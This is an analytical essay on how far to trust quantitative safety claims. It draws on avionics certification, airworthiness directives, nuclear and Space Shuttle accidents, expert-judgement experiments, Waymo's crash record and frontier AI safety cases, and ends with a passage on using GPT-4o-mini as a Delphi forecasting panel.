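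Pilots may also deserve some of the credit for the record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) describes how a sensor unit on a Boeing 777 failed near Perth and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose. If pilots have been rescuing aircraft from faulty automation, accident counts understate how often the automation goes wrong, and the record might not carry over to an aircraft, or any other system, with nobody to take over.

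Daniels is more cautious in this earlier article than he and Tudor were in 2022. He finds the absence of software accidents "comforting and surprising", and says that no public data exist on how many defects remain in certified software. Even software developed to Level A, the highest level, is far from free of defects. He cites an analysis by Andy German that found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A software and Level B, the next level down, although Level A requires more work. An anomaly found by a code-checking tool need not cause a failure, so the analysis doesn't show that the two levels are equally safe. But it does mean that nobody can assume a stricter process has reduced *d* proportionately.

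Daniels also quotes John Rushby's suggestion that the guidance works partly because of things it does not mention, such as safety culture, experience and conservatism. Rushby worried that outsourcing might weaken these. If he is right, the past record would be a poor guide to software from a new company that follows the same written process.

In *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, Shooman (1996) studied how often avionics software has problems short of an accident. These problems are more common than accidents, so counting them can give a rate even when no accidents have occurred. However, someone would then have to judge how many of the problems could have been catastrophic, and software from before 1996 was much smaller and simpler than today's.

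Experiments could provide some of the missing data. Daniels proposes that separate teams verify the same existing program to different levels and record the defects they find and the effort they spend. Daniels and Tudor describe a related trial that Warwick University ran in 2018. The organizers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six real automotive functions. One person reviewed them by hand, another used a standard tool, and a third used a formal tool called Modelworks. Each approach found all 48, and Modelworks was 60% to 80% faster.

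Modelworks also found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Daniels and Tudor rightly present this as a success for the tool, but it also suggests that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If the planted errors were typical, a reviewer who found all 48 would probably miss fewer than 6% of real ones, yet two of the three approaches missed the only real error in the trial. One real error is too few to support any rate, time ran out before one of the comparisons was complete, and Tudor's company sells Modelworks. Still, the trial is a reason to be wary of estimating *d* from how well reviewers find planted errors.

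### Airworthiness directives

Regulators correct many flaws before anyone is hurt. When evidence shows that a certified aircraft may not be safe enough, they can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to take action to restore an acceptable level of safety (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *What are Airworthiness Directives?*). Slides for a 2024 talk by Bishop and colleagues give these directives as an example of dangerous flaws found and fixed after approval. Directives are public and numerous, so they look like a good way to count how often safety claims are wrong.

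The raw number of airworthiness directives is nearly useless for measuring how often accepted safety claims have been wrong. *Recent Airworthiness Directives*, a list from the Australian regulator CASA, contained 117 for one three-month period, a rate of more than 450 a year. Its entries include inspections of an engine turbine, a bracket for a helicopter's pedals, and a drive shaft that might crack. Some cracks do mean that the original analysis was wrong, but in other cases the designers expected the part to wear and the directive only changes how often mechanics inspect it.

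Airworthiness directives can also concern record-keeping errors. In December 2025 the FAA proposed one because the manufacturer's instructions for modifying a helicopter rotor part were wrong, and two parts ended up with the same part number and serial number. Mechanics could have used the wrong maintenance record as a result. That is a safety problem, but the design itself may have been as safe as its developers claimed.

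A single flaw can appear more than once in a count of directives. In the same example, the FAA was following a directive that EASA had issued ten months earlier. Regulators also replace their own directives. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2025) supersedes one from 2021, so a simple count would include both.

Other directives are more relevant to estimating *d*. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aspen Avionics, Inc* (2020) restricted how pilots could use certain in-service cockpit displays. It covered both primary flight displays and emergency backup displays from the same product family. An analyst who had treated a primary display and its backup as independent would have had reason to reconsider that assumption.

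The order that changed the MAX's flight manual in November 2018 was an airworthiness directive too. A simple count gives it the same weight as the directive about duplicate serial numbers. To estimate *d*, someone would have to read each directive and decide whether it revealed an error in the original safety case and whether that error made the claimed figure false. The estimate would be the share of approved types with at least one such error.

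This would still miss flaws that nobody has found, and older types would look worse partly because people have had longer to examine them. Directives are even weaker evidence about *w*, because when engineers correct a flaw before it causes an accident, the flaw may have been mild, or it may have been serious but found in time.

A better source would be an ongoing comparison between each safety assessment and what happens in service. Bond (2006), in *Aircraft System Safety*, proposed one after finding that equipment in service can be less reliable than its designers expected. Operators would report failures to a central database, and analysts would use them to update the reliability figures and check whether the original hazard assessment still held. Fifteen years later, Vincent found no such systematic process for checking the assumptions behind safety assessments. One practical difficulty,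 according to the Flight Safety Foundation, is that the existing databases would have to be much more standardized before they could be combined.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

In March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The water knocked out its backup power, and three reactor cores melted. Nuclear engineers calculate how often such an accident should happen, but because there are few reactors and even fewer accidents, the observed rate depends heavily on how people count.

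In a hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors that each run for 40 years, a claimed rate of one core-damage accident per 100,000 years of operation gives an expected 400 × 40 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.16, accidents. If the claimed rate is correct, the chance of at least one accident is about 15%, and the chance of three or more independent accidents is about 0.06%. Counting Fukushima as one event therefore gives little reason to doubt the claim, but an analyst who counted its three melted reactors as separate accidents would reject it. Counting one event is the better test of how often such events begin, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. But a safety case that treated the three reactors as independent would have been wrong about how bad the event could be.

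Nuclear accidents are rare, so studies of the nuclear record, such as the one by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that Bishop and colleagues cite, also include lesser incidents. This has the same drawback as counting avionics problems, because someone must decide how close each incident came to disaster.

People can also dispute whether an accident refutes a safety claim. Bishop and colleagues cite John Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), which is about the efforts to protect the credibility of nuclear reliability assessments after the disaster. A defender might argue that the calculations were correct for any wave the designers had planned for, or that the plant was unusually exposed and engineers elsewhere have since fixed the problem. Both arguments may be true, but the first replaces a claim about the plant's safety with a claim about its safety in the conditions its designers expected,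 which is not what the people living nearby need to know. If analysts exclude every failed claim on the grounds that its assumptions were wrong, *d* will always be zero. A fair count would use the claim as its makers stated it before the accident.

The Space Shuttle shows how a record of safe operation can mislead. NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, both with their crews. In each case engineers had seen the cause on earlier flights, when hot gas damaged the seals of the booster rockets or foam broke off the fuel tank. Those flights counted as successes because the crews came home safely. If NASA had counted near misses as failures, some of those flights would have lowered confidence in the Shuttle instead of raising it. An estimate of *w* from past operation therefore depends on what the operators count as a failure, which they need to agree on before the first flight.

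### From a record to a figure

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggests a more direct way to estimate *d* for software. Researchers would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that all met the relevant DO-178C objectives, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake. The researchers could compare these estimates with the number of real systems that had never failed in this way.

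Suppose they found 100 such systems, and none had ever failed. We could then be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of systems like these go on to fail. That would be useful, but the one-in-a-billion claim in the earlier example needed a doubt below about one in a million. Showing this from experience alone would take a perfect record from about three million independent systems. We can therefore use history to show that the doubt is too large to ignore, but to show that it is small enough to ignore, we also need good evidence that *w* is low.

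To estimate the risk to someone boarding a new type of airliner, analysts may not need separate figures for *d*, the chance that a type's safety claim is false, and the typical danger of a type whose claim is false. Suppose 100 new types each make a million flights in their first years, and one has two crashes from design errors while the others have none. The average risk is two crashes in 100 million flights, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, which already includes the chance that a claim is false.

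The same average could arise if 1% of types have a false claim and a crash rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, or if 10% do and the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Milder errors are harder to rule out from a safe flight record. If the other types carry almost no risk, a million safe flights would reduce the chance that a new type's claim is false from 1% to about 0.14% in the first case, but only from 10% to about 8% in the second.

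Analysts would also have to count only the early flights of each type. Suppose that the regulator grounds the faulty type after its second crash, the manufacturer corrects it, and all 100 types reach 20 million flights each without another accident. The lifetime average is then two crashes in two billion flights, or one in a billion. The industry would appear to have met its target, although passengers on the early flights faced twenty times that risk on average. A good long-term record such as aviation's partly reflects how well people correct false claims, so it can make the claims look more accurate than they were when regulators accepted them.

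## Whether assessors can judge their doubt, and whether the figure changes decisions

Assessors can use records of past failures to estimate roughly how often safety claims of a given kind turn out to be false, but they still have to judge each case. If people's judgements of *d* and *w* are little better than guesses, so is the worst-case bound. Even a good figure is worth working out only if it would change someone's decision.

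### Twelve experts and one safety function

Bloomfield and colleagues published an experiment in 2007 on how experts judge a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). The 12 experts came from several European countries. All were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them.

The experts judged the same safety function four times. The first judgement followed a 20-minute presentation about the system, which came from a European nuclear research project. Each expert could then ask for more information, which the researchers gave to that person alone. In the third phase the researchers presented all of this information to the whole group, and in the last phase the experts could discuss their judgements.

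Three of the twelve doubted the system so strongly that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, meaning a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.01. But their beliefs implied a mean pfd of about 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

These two figures also limit how bad the nine experts could have thought the system was. If 90% of their belief lay below 0.01 and the mean was 0.01, the pfd averaged at most 0.1 over the other 10%. The worst-case formula is more pessimistic. With *w* set to 1, it gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, about eleven times the experts' mean.

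Nobody knew the true pfd, so the experiment can't show whether the nine or the three doubters were closer. The result depends on whether the doubters' estimates are included. If each doubter had put the pfd at 0.1, the average for all twelve would have been about 0.03, well inside SIL 1.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Professional analysts can differ much more than this. From 1998 to 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams included a British regulator, a Norwegian-owned consultancy and several research institutes. They all had the same documents, visited the site once and could send questions to the staff. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

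Six teams estimated how often each accident in a shared set would happen. Their first estimates for one pipe rupture differed by a factor of 20,000. Some of the differences came from misunderstandings, such as about how many metres of pipe to include. The organizers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

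| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams came much closer on the pipes, but their estimates for the ship's arm still differed by a factor of 600. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore understate the remaining differences when they describe them as mostly one or two orders of magnitude, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. For the truck's tank, the gap widened after one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

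Nobody knows the true frequencies, but if two estimates differ by a factor of 14,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

Most of that gap came from a single team, which divided the failure of the truck's arm into four causes. It found general failure data for only one, the arm breaking. It had to guess how often a truck would move by accident, a flange would be defective or someone would connect the flanges badly, and these guesses dominated its total. The six estimates average about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, roughly 140 times the median, and nearly all of that average comes from this team. The team considered careless connections separately and may have been nearest the truth, even though dropping its estimate would make the exercise look much better.

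Other differences arose because teams used different databases, or chose different numbers from the same one. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's error range for its own result was much narrower than the spread between teams. This suggests that asking analysts how sure they are is a poor way to estimate *d*.

### How well experts judge probabilities

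Experts are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Checking this requires questions with known answers, which neither exercise had.

The largest body of such evidence comes from a method that Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts ask experts for a best guess and a range for quantities in their field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. The analysts then give more weight to the experts who did well. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts and 580 such questions. Compared with combining the experts' best guesses with equal weights, combining their full ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 46%, and combining the ranges with performance weights improved them by 65%. An earlier working paper (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gave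 29% and 58%, so the exact gains depend on the analysis, but performance weighting gave the larger gain in both papers.

This suggests that a regulator should ask assessors for a range of values, and should test the assessors before relying on them. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status.

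However, these tests are far too short to check the confidence that safety claims need. The working paper covered 49 studies and 580 questions, or about twelve questions per study. An assessor whose "99% certain" statements are true only 95% of the time would get all twelve right more than half the time. But this error would raise *d* from 1% to 5% and the worst-case bound about fivefold.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, are more pessimistic about judgements of safety risk. They conclude that experts estimate risk no more accurately than other people, and that methods of combining the estimates do not make them more valid. They also point out that people trust an analysis more when it uses several experts and a formal procedure, whether or not it has become more accurate. Their conclusion about combining estimates seems to conflict with Cooke's results, but Cooke's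 weights come from questions whose answers can be checked, while nobody can check an estimate of one accident in a billion flights within a working life. It is still not known whether experts who do well on checkable questions also estimate such rare events well.

Consulting more experts may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are common enough to dominate an average. The average may therefore never settle down as the number of forecasts grows. The truck unloading arm is an example with six forecasts.

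Feedback is probably the main thing missing. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and their probabilities of rain are known for being well calibrated. Someone who approves a reactor protection system may never learn whether the safety claim was true, because a system ten times as likely to fail as its target allows can still run for decades without an accident. The twelve experts received more information and heard one another's views, but they didn't get this kind of feedback, since nobody could tell them the answer. Such discussion can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

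Researchers could test assessors directly by giving them disguised safety cases for systems that have since run for many years, asking for *d* and *w*, and comparing the answers with what happened. With 100 independent cases judged at 99% confidence, a calibrated assessor should have about one false claim. An assessor whose claims hold only 95% of the time should have about five, and would have only a 4% chance of one or none. For claims at 99.9% confidence, the test would need about ten times as many cases. Researchers would also check *w* by counting how often a false claim turned out to be worse than the assessor had thought possible.

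Researchers have done parts of this in other fields. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes a 2021–2024 exercise in which 21 teams modelled ammonia releases and the organizers compared the results with measurements from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. *Long range subjective probability* used experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about rare changes, such as a country's borders moving. Nobody could score these forecasts in full until 2022. Regulators could start a similar record by writing down *d* and *w* at each approval. Strigini announced in 2025 that he and his colleagues would publish an analysis of airworthiness directives, which might give some answers sooner.

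### What changes the bound

Poor figures do not always lead to poor decisions. In the ammonia exercise, the six teams also estimated how many people an accident could affect. At a frequency of one in 100,000 per year, their answers ranged from 20 people to 2,000. The Dutch limit would have allowed 10, so all six put the plant above it, though the organizers had invented an unrealistically dense population around the plant. The spread mattered much more to a planner deciding how far from the plant to allow building. For the rupture of a pressurized tank, one team's result implied a fatal zone of 570 metres and another's 3,800 metres.

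An assessor can examine the worst-case bound in the same way, by changing each input to see which changes matter. The base case is the earlier example, with a claimed bound *q* of one in a billion per flight, a doubt *d* of 1% and a worst value *w* of one in a thousand.

| Case | Bound for the next flight | Compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| *q* ten times higher (10⁻⁸) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09% higher |
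| *q* ten times lower (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.009% lower |
| 1,000 safe flights completed | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 times lower |
| *d* ten times lower (0.1%) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times lower |
| *w* a hundred times lower (10⁻⁵) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 times lower |
| Both *d* = 0.1% and *w* = 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 909 times lower |

The bound is almost exactly *d* times *w* until it gets close to *q*. Halving *d* or *w* therefore has the same effect, and developers should work on whichever is easier to halve, which will often be *w*. For example, a simple backup that fails on one demand in 100, independently of the main system, would cut *w* from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In their 2024 slides, Bishop and colleagues mark improving confidence in the main claim as "hard!" and ask whether any easy gains remain.

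Developers could even weaken the main claim. If claiming 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹ halved the doubt, perhaps because a simpler design would be enough, the bound on the next flight's risk would halve too.

Rough inputs are enough for choosing what to work on, as in the example of the two shutdown systems. An assessor who is wrong by a factor of 100 about *d* or *w* would still be right not to spend the next year's budget on lowering *q*, at least as far as early risk is concerned. But the same error makes the bound wrong by a factor of about 100, which matters when deciding whether the system is safe enough.

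### When the bound misleads

The bound may keep useful systems out of service. Suppose an old warning system allows two accidents per million flights, a rate known from long experience. A new one has the figures of the base case, so its bound is ten per million. A regulator who compared this worst case with the old system's average would keep the old system. But if false claims typically mean an accident rate of about four per million, roughly that of the 737 MAX before it was grounded, the new system's expected rate is about 1% of that, or 0.04 per million, which is one-fiftieth of the old system's rate.

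Bloomfield and colleagues themselves called this reasoning "unforgiving" and said more work was needed to find out how conservative it is. They also suggested that, instead of being refused outright, a system could start with a provisional SIL that reflects the early doubt, and operators could use it for more demanding work after a period without failures. This is a good answer where a less critical use exists, but it doesn't help with a flight-control system, which has to control an aircraft from the first day.

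The bound can also rank two options wrongly, even when all the inputs are right. For example, a complex design might have the base-case figures, and a simple one a claim of 10⁻⁷, a doubt of 0.5% and the same *w*. The bound for the next flight is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the complex design and 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the simple one, so the simple design looks about twice as safe. But over ten million flights, the worst-case chance of at least one accident is about 2% for the complex design and 63% for the simple one. The claimed figure matters a great deal over a long service life, because a system that only just meets its claim runs that risk on every flight. A regulator therefore has to calculate the bound for the period the decision covers. A wrong guess at *w* can also reverse the ranking. If the worst value for the complex design were really 10⁻⁵, its bound for the next flight would be about fifty times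 lower than the simple design's.

Developers could also tune the bound to get the answer they want. Suppose the limit is one in a million per flight. In the base case, the bound is ten times too high. If the developers lower *d* from 1% to 0.3%, and *w* from one in a thousand to three in ten thousand, the bound becomes 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the system passes. Nobody could prove either change wrong. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay about forecasts of human extinction, warns that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is a number, even without a sound method behind it. People would be inclined to trust a tuned bound for the same reason.

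Regulators can make tuning harder by setting standard values of *d* and *w* for each class of system before any developer applies, and by accepting lower values only for specific evidence, such as a tested backup. However, a standard value will be too harsh on some systems and too lenient on others.

### A range or a grade instead

An assessor who can't defend a single figure could give a range. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends reporting two figures that leave room for uncommitted belief, as Dempster–Shafer theory does. "Belief" is the weight of the evidence for a statement, and "Plausibility" is one minus the weight of the evidence against it.

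Suppose the evidence supports a safety claim with a weight of 90% and counts against it with a weight of 2%, and the other 8% is ignorance. The doubt is then between 2% and 10%, and with a worst value of one in a thousand the bound is between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. If the limit is 10⁻³, the regulator can approve the system without settling the 8%. If it is 10⁻⁵, the application fails even if all of the 8% turns out to support the claim. Further study of the 8% could change the decision only if the limit is inside the range, which the regulator could not learn from a single bound. But a cautious regulator who must decide now will use the upper end of the range, and so will again be relying on a single bound. Lohn also warns that when experts contradict one another, Belief and Plausibility may no longer work as lower and upper limits on a probability.

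Verbal grades avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently. In the ammonia exercise, the teams meant different things by "catastrophic event" and "likely event", and several changed their definitions from one project to the next. The seventh team graded accidents by how many independent things had to go wrong. It ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely accidents, while four of the other six teams ranked it as the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues note that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good each one is.

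A grade is more useful when it has a fixed consequence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if a claim rests mainly on expert judgement and on having followed a standard, assessors should lower it by, for example, two SILs. A system proposed as SIL 4, with a pfd below 10⁻⁴, would then count as SIL 2, with a pfd below 10⁻². The assessor doesn't have to state a doubt, but the rule implies that the doubt about the original claim is less than about 1%, because otherwise the worst-case bound, with *w* set to 1, would not stay below 10⁻².

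Researchers could test whether any of these formats improves decisions by giving regulators and assessors the same disguised safety cases, including some for systems that later proved unsafe. They would randomly assign each person to see the claimed figure alone, the bound, the range or a grade. Each person would then decide whether to approve the system, on what conditions, and which further work to pay for. If the bound is useful, people who see it should ask for backups more often for the unsafe systems, without rejecting many more of the safe ones. If their decisions are much the same as the other groups', developers and regulators could stop debating *w*.

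## Safety claims about self-driving cars and frontier AI models

Regulators of aircraft and reactors have decades of records. Self-driving cars have only a few years of driving with nobody at the wheel, and their software keeps changing. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have an even shorter record. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering depends on a human who can take over, behaviour that engineers can test, and a well-defined operating environment. Systems that learn from data often lack all three. An automatic emergency brake, for example, has to act before any driver could take over.

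### How many miles without a death

Suppose human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a common figure for American roads. If a self-driving fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be exp(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × m), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore give 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. To show with the same confidence that its death rate is at most half the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death.

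Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the first of these distances. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But the record includes at least one death. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove away.

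The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the benchmark of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so this death has to count too. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts a death once however many vehicles were in the crash. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need about ten more months without another death. Over the miles driven so far, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no more than one death about 21% of the time.

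The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it covers the whole country, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo drives mainly on city streets. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles.

### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Clubic gives Waymo's own comparison with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table's last two columns follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

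| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | about 92 | about 6 |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 | about 406 | about 16 |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction would be at least 87% with 95% confidence even for serious crashes, of which Waymo had only about three. The remaining doubt is therefore mostly about the benchmark, which Waymo calculated itself.

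One questionable step is a 32% correction for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, though without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* also notes that the comparison leaves out freeways, that it hardly ever snows in these cities, and that Waymo cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

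Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A crash is less likely to injure anyone if one of the cars is empty, so part of the reduction may also come from empty cars rather than better driving. The pedestrian figure avoids this problem, since an empty car can hurt a pedestrian as badly as a full one, and that figure shows an even larger reduction.

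The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body run by American car insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using data from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to the company's own figure for the longer period. But in Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, so an average over several cities can hide worse results in one of them.

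In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, and say that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That may be true, and someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with automatic braking needs a comparison between those two. But a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis cares about how they compare with the drivers they would replace.

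The evidence for fewer injuries in these cities is therefore good, but it is less certain that deaths have fallen as much. If Waymo's serious crashes are as likely to kill as those of human drivers, deaths should be about 95% less frequent too. But software may fail in ways that human drivers do not, and a rare kind of failure could be especially deadly without adding much to the injury count.

### When the software changes

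Waymo's 271 million miles have been driven since 2019 by many versions of its software. A strict assessor would restart the count after each significant update. If Waymo released one every quarter, each version would drive about 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 58% chance of driving that far without a death, so a quarter without one would be very weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

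For injuries, one quarter is enough to notice a serious problem. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes, and Waymo would have about 34 at its average rate. If an update doubled that rate, the company would notice within months. Frequent updates therefore weaken a claim about deaths much more than a claim about injuries.

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust each version needs far fewer miles. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before a new version drives anywhere, that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the approximation for accident-free operation given earlier, once the version has driven 3.7 million miles without a death, the remaining 10% doubt adds at most another 1.09 per 100 million miles to the worst-case bound. Driving that far takes about a week at Waymo's recent pace. After a full quarter without a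 death, the doubt adds about 8% of the 1.09 rate.

This result is much more encouraging than the 275 million miles, but it depends almost entirely on the assessor's 90% confidence. After every major update, the assessor has to justify that confidence again using simulations, test drives and knowledge of what the developers changed. The week of driving also has to represent later driving, including weather and roadworks that the cars may not have met that week. In May 2026, according to *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, even though federal data showed no incidents at construction sites in Phoenix.

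### What a crash record leaves out

Federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. Infobae counts 797 such crashes in six months. Many were trivial; in Phoenix, 40% of Waymo's collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The reports contain much less information about near misses, such as when the software fails to notice a danger but another driver avoids it.

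In an example from Salako and Muhammad's work on incomplete data, a safety monitor checks each move planned by the main driving software and either allows it or intervenes. If the monitor allowed a move, analysts can usually tell whether that was right from the recording of what happened next. If it braked, they have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, because nobody can observe it.

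Salako and Muhammad's invented log includes a car travelling at 14.5 metres per second, with another road user 20.9 metres ahead and the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor missed the danger and allowed the planned move when it should have intervened. About two decisions earlier, in almost the same situation, it had raised a false alarm and intervened unnecessarily. A record of only the number of errors would not distinguish between the two. The simulations can also be wrong, and the calculations do not include that uncertainty.

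After one error, as described earlier, this monitor needs about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions if the analyst ignores the type of error, and about 10¹³ if the analyst accounts for it. Salako and Muhammad's targets are illustrative, and they do not convert decisions into miles. If a car averages 20 miles per hour and its monitor makes ten decisions per second, these come to about 5.6 million and 5.6 billion miles. At its recent rate, Waymo drives the shorter distance in less than two weeks, while the longer one is about twenty times its total recorded mileage.

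Those distances are too uncertain to use as requirements, partly because ten decisions made within one second are hardly independent. But they show how much a single missing label can matter after a failure.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also says that the summary figures companies publish can serve as publicity and play down unusual situations and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he thinks current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Both of Harkey's points can be true, because a record can be good enough to show that today's fleet causes fewer injuries but too crude to show how a bigger fleet with newer software might fail.

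### An argument from inability

Developers of frontier AI models can't use miles driven as evidence of safety, as developers of self-driving cars can. For a less capable model, they can argue that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm (an inability argument). For a more capable one, they have to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model can be trusted not to cause it (a trustworthiness argument).

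In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues examine an inability argument about cyberattacks, based on a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues. The top claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One subclaim is that the model would not give attackers significant help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards. Developers can support this, for example, by showing that the model scores no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of hacking tasks.

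The other subclaim is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on responding quickly after release. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical version, the developer takes at most one day to detect any new kind of attack, five more to revise the safety case and one more to take the model offline. A further claim is that an attack enabled by the model would do less than $1 billion of damage in those seven days, because no earlier new kind of attack did more in the week after its detection.

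That last step is weak because the earlier attacks happened without help from such a model, and the worry is that the model might make attacks faster or more damaging. This part of the case also assumes that the model might help with a new kind of attack and relies on people to limit the damage, so it is no longer an argument from inability.

### From seven judgements to one

Barrett and colleagues then tried to calculate confidence in the seven-day response. They invented probabilities for how well the evidence supports each step, and for whether that evidence is sound and applies to real conditions.

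| Step | Support from the evidence | Evidence sound and relevant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They were also 80% confident of no delay between the steps. Multiplying the three products by this 80% gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day response. Adding the seven doubts gives 150%, so the guaranteed confidence by that more cautious method is zero. Each of the seven judgements would need about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% by either method, and the seven-day response is only a small part of the whole safety case.

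The 17% comes from illustrative inputs, so it is not an estimate for any real model. It also depends partly on how the claim is worded, because the calculation counts a detection that takes 25 hours as a failure even if the developer makes up the lost hour later. Barrett and colleagues recognize that the steps affect one another, since the same team and budget may support all three.

Harm on this path requires a new kind of attack that the model makes possible, a slow response, and serious damage before the model goes offline. A risk calculation would need the probabilities of all three, and the 17% concerns only the second, so low confidence in the response does not mean a high probability of disaster. The claim also does not define "unacceptable cyber risk", so it gives no bound *q* for the worst-case formula.

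### Asking a model for the probabilities

In a real case, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process ended after five rounds, or sooner if the answers came close together.

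They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, and its answers were less extreme. This is a useful check, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

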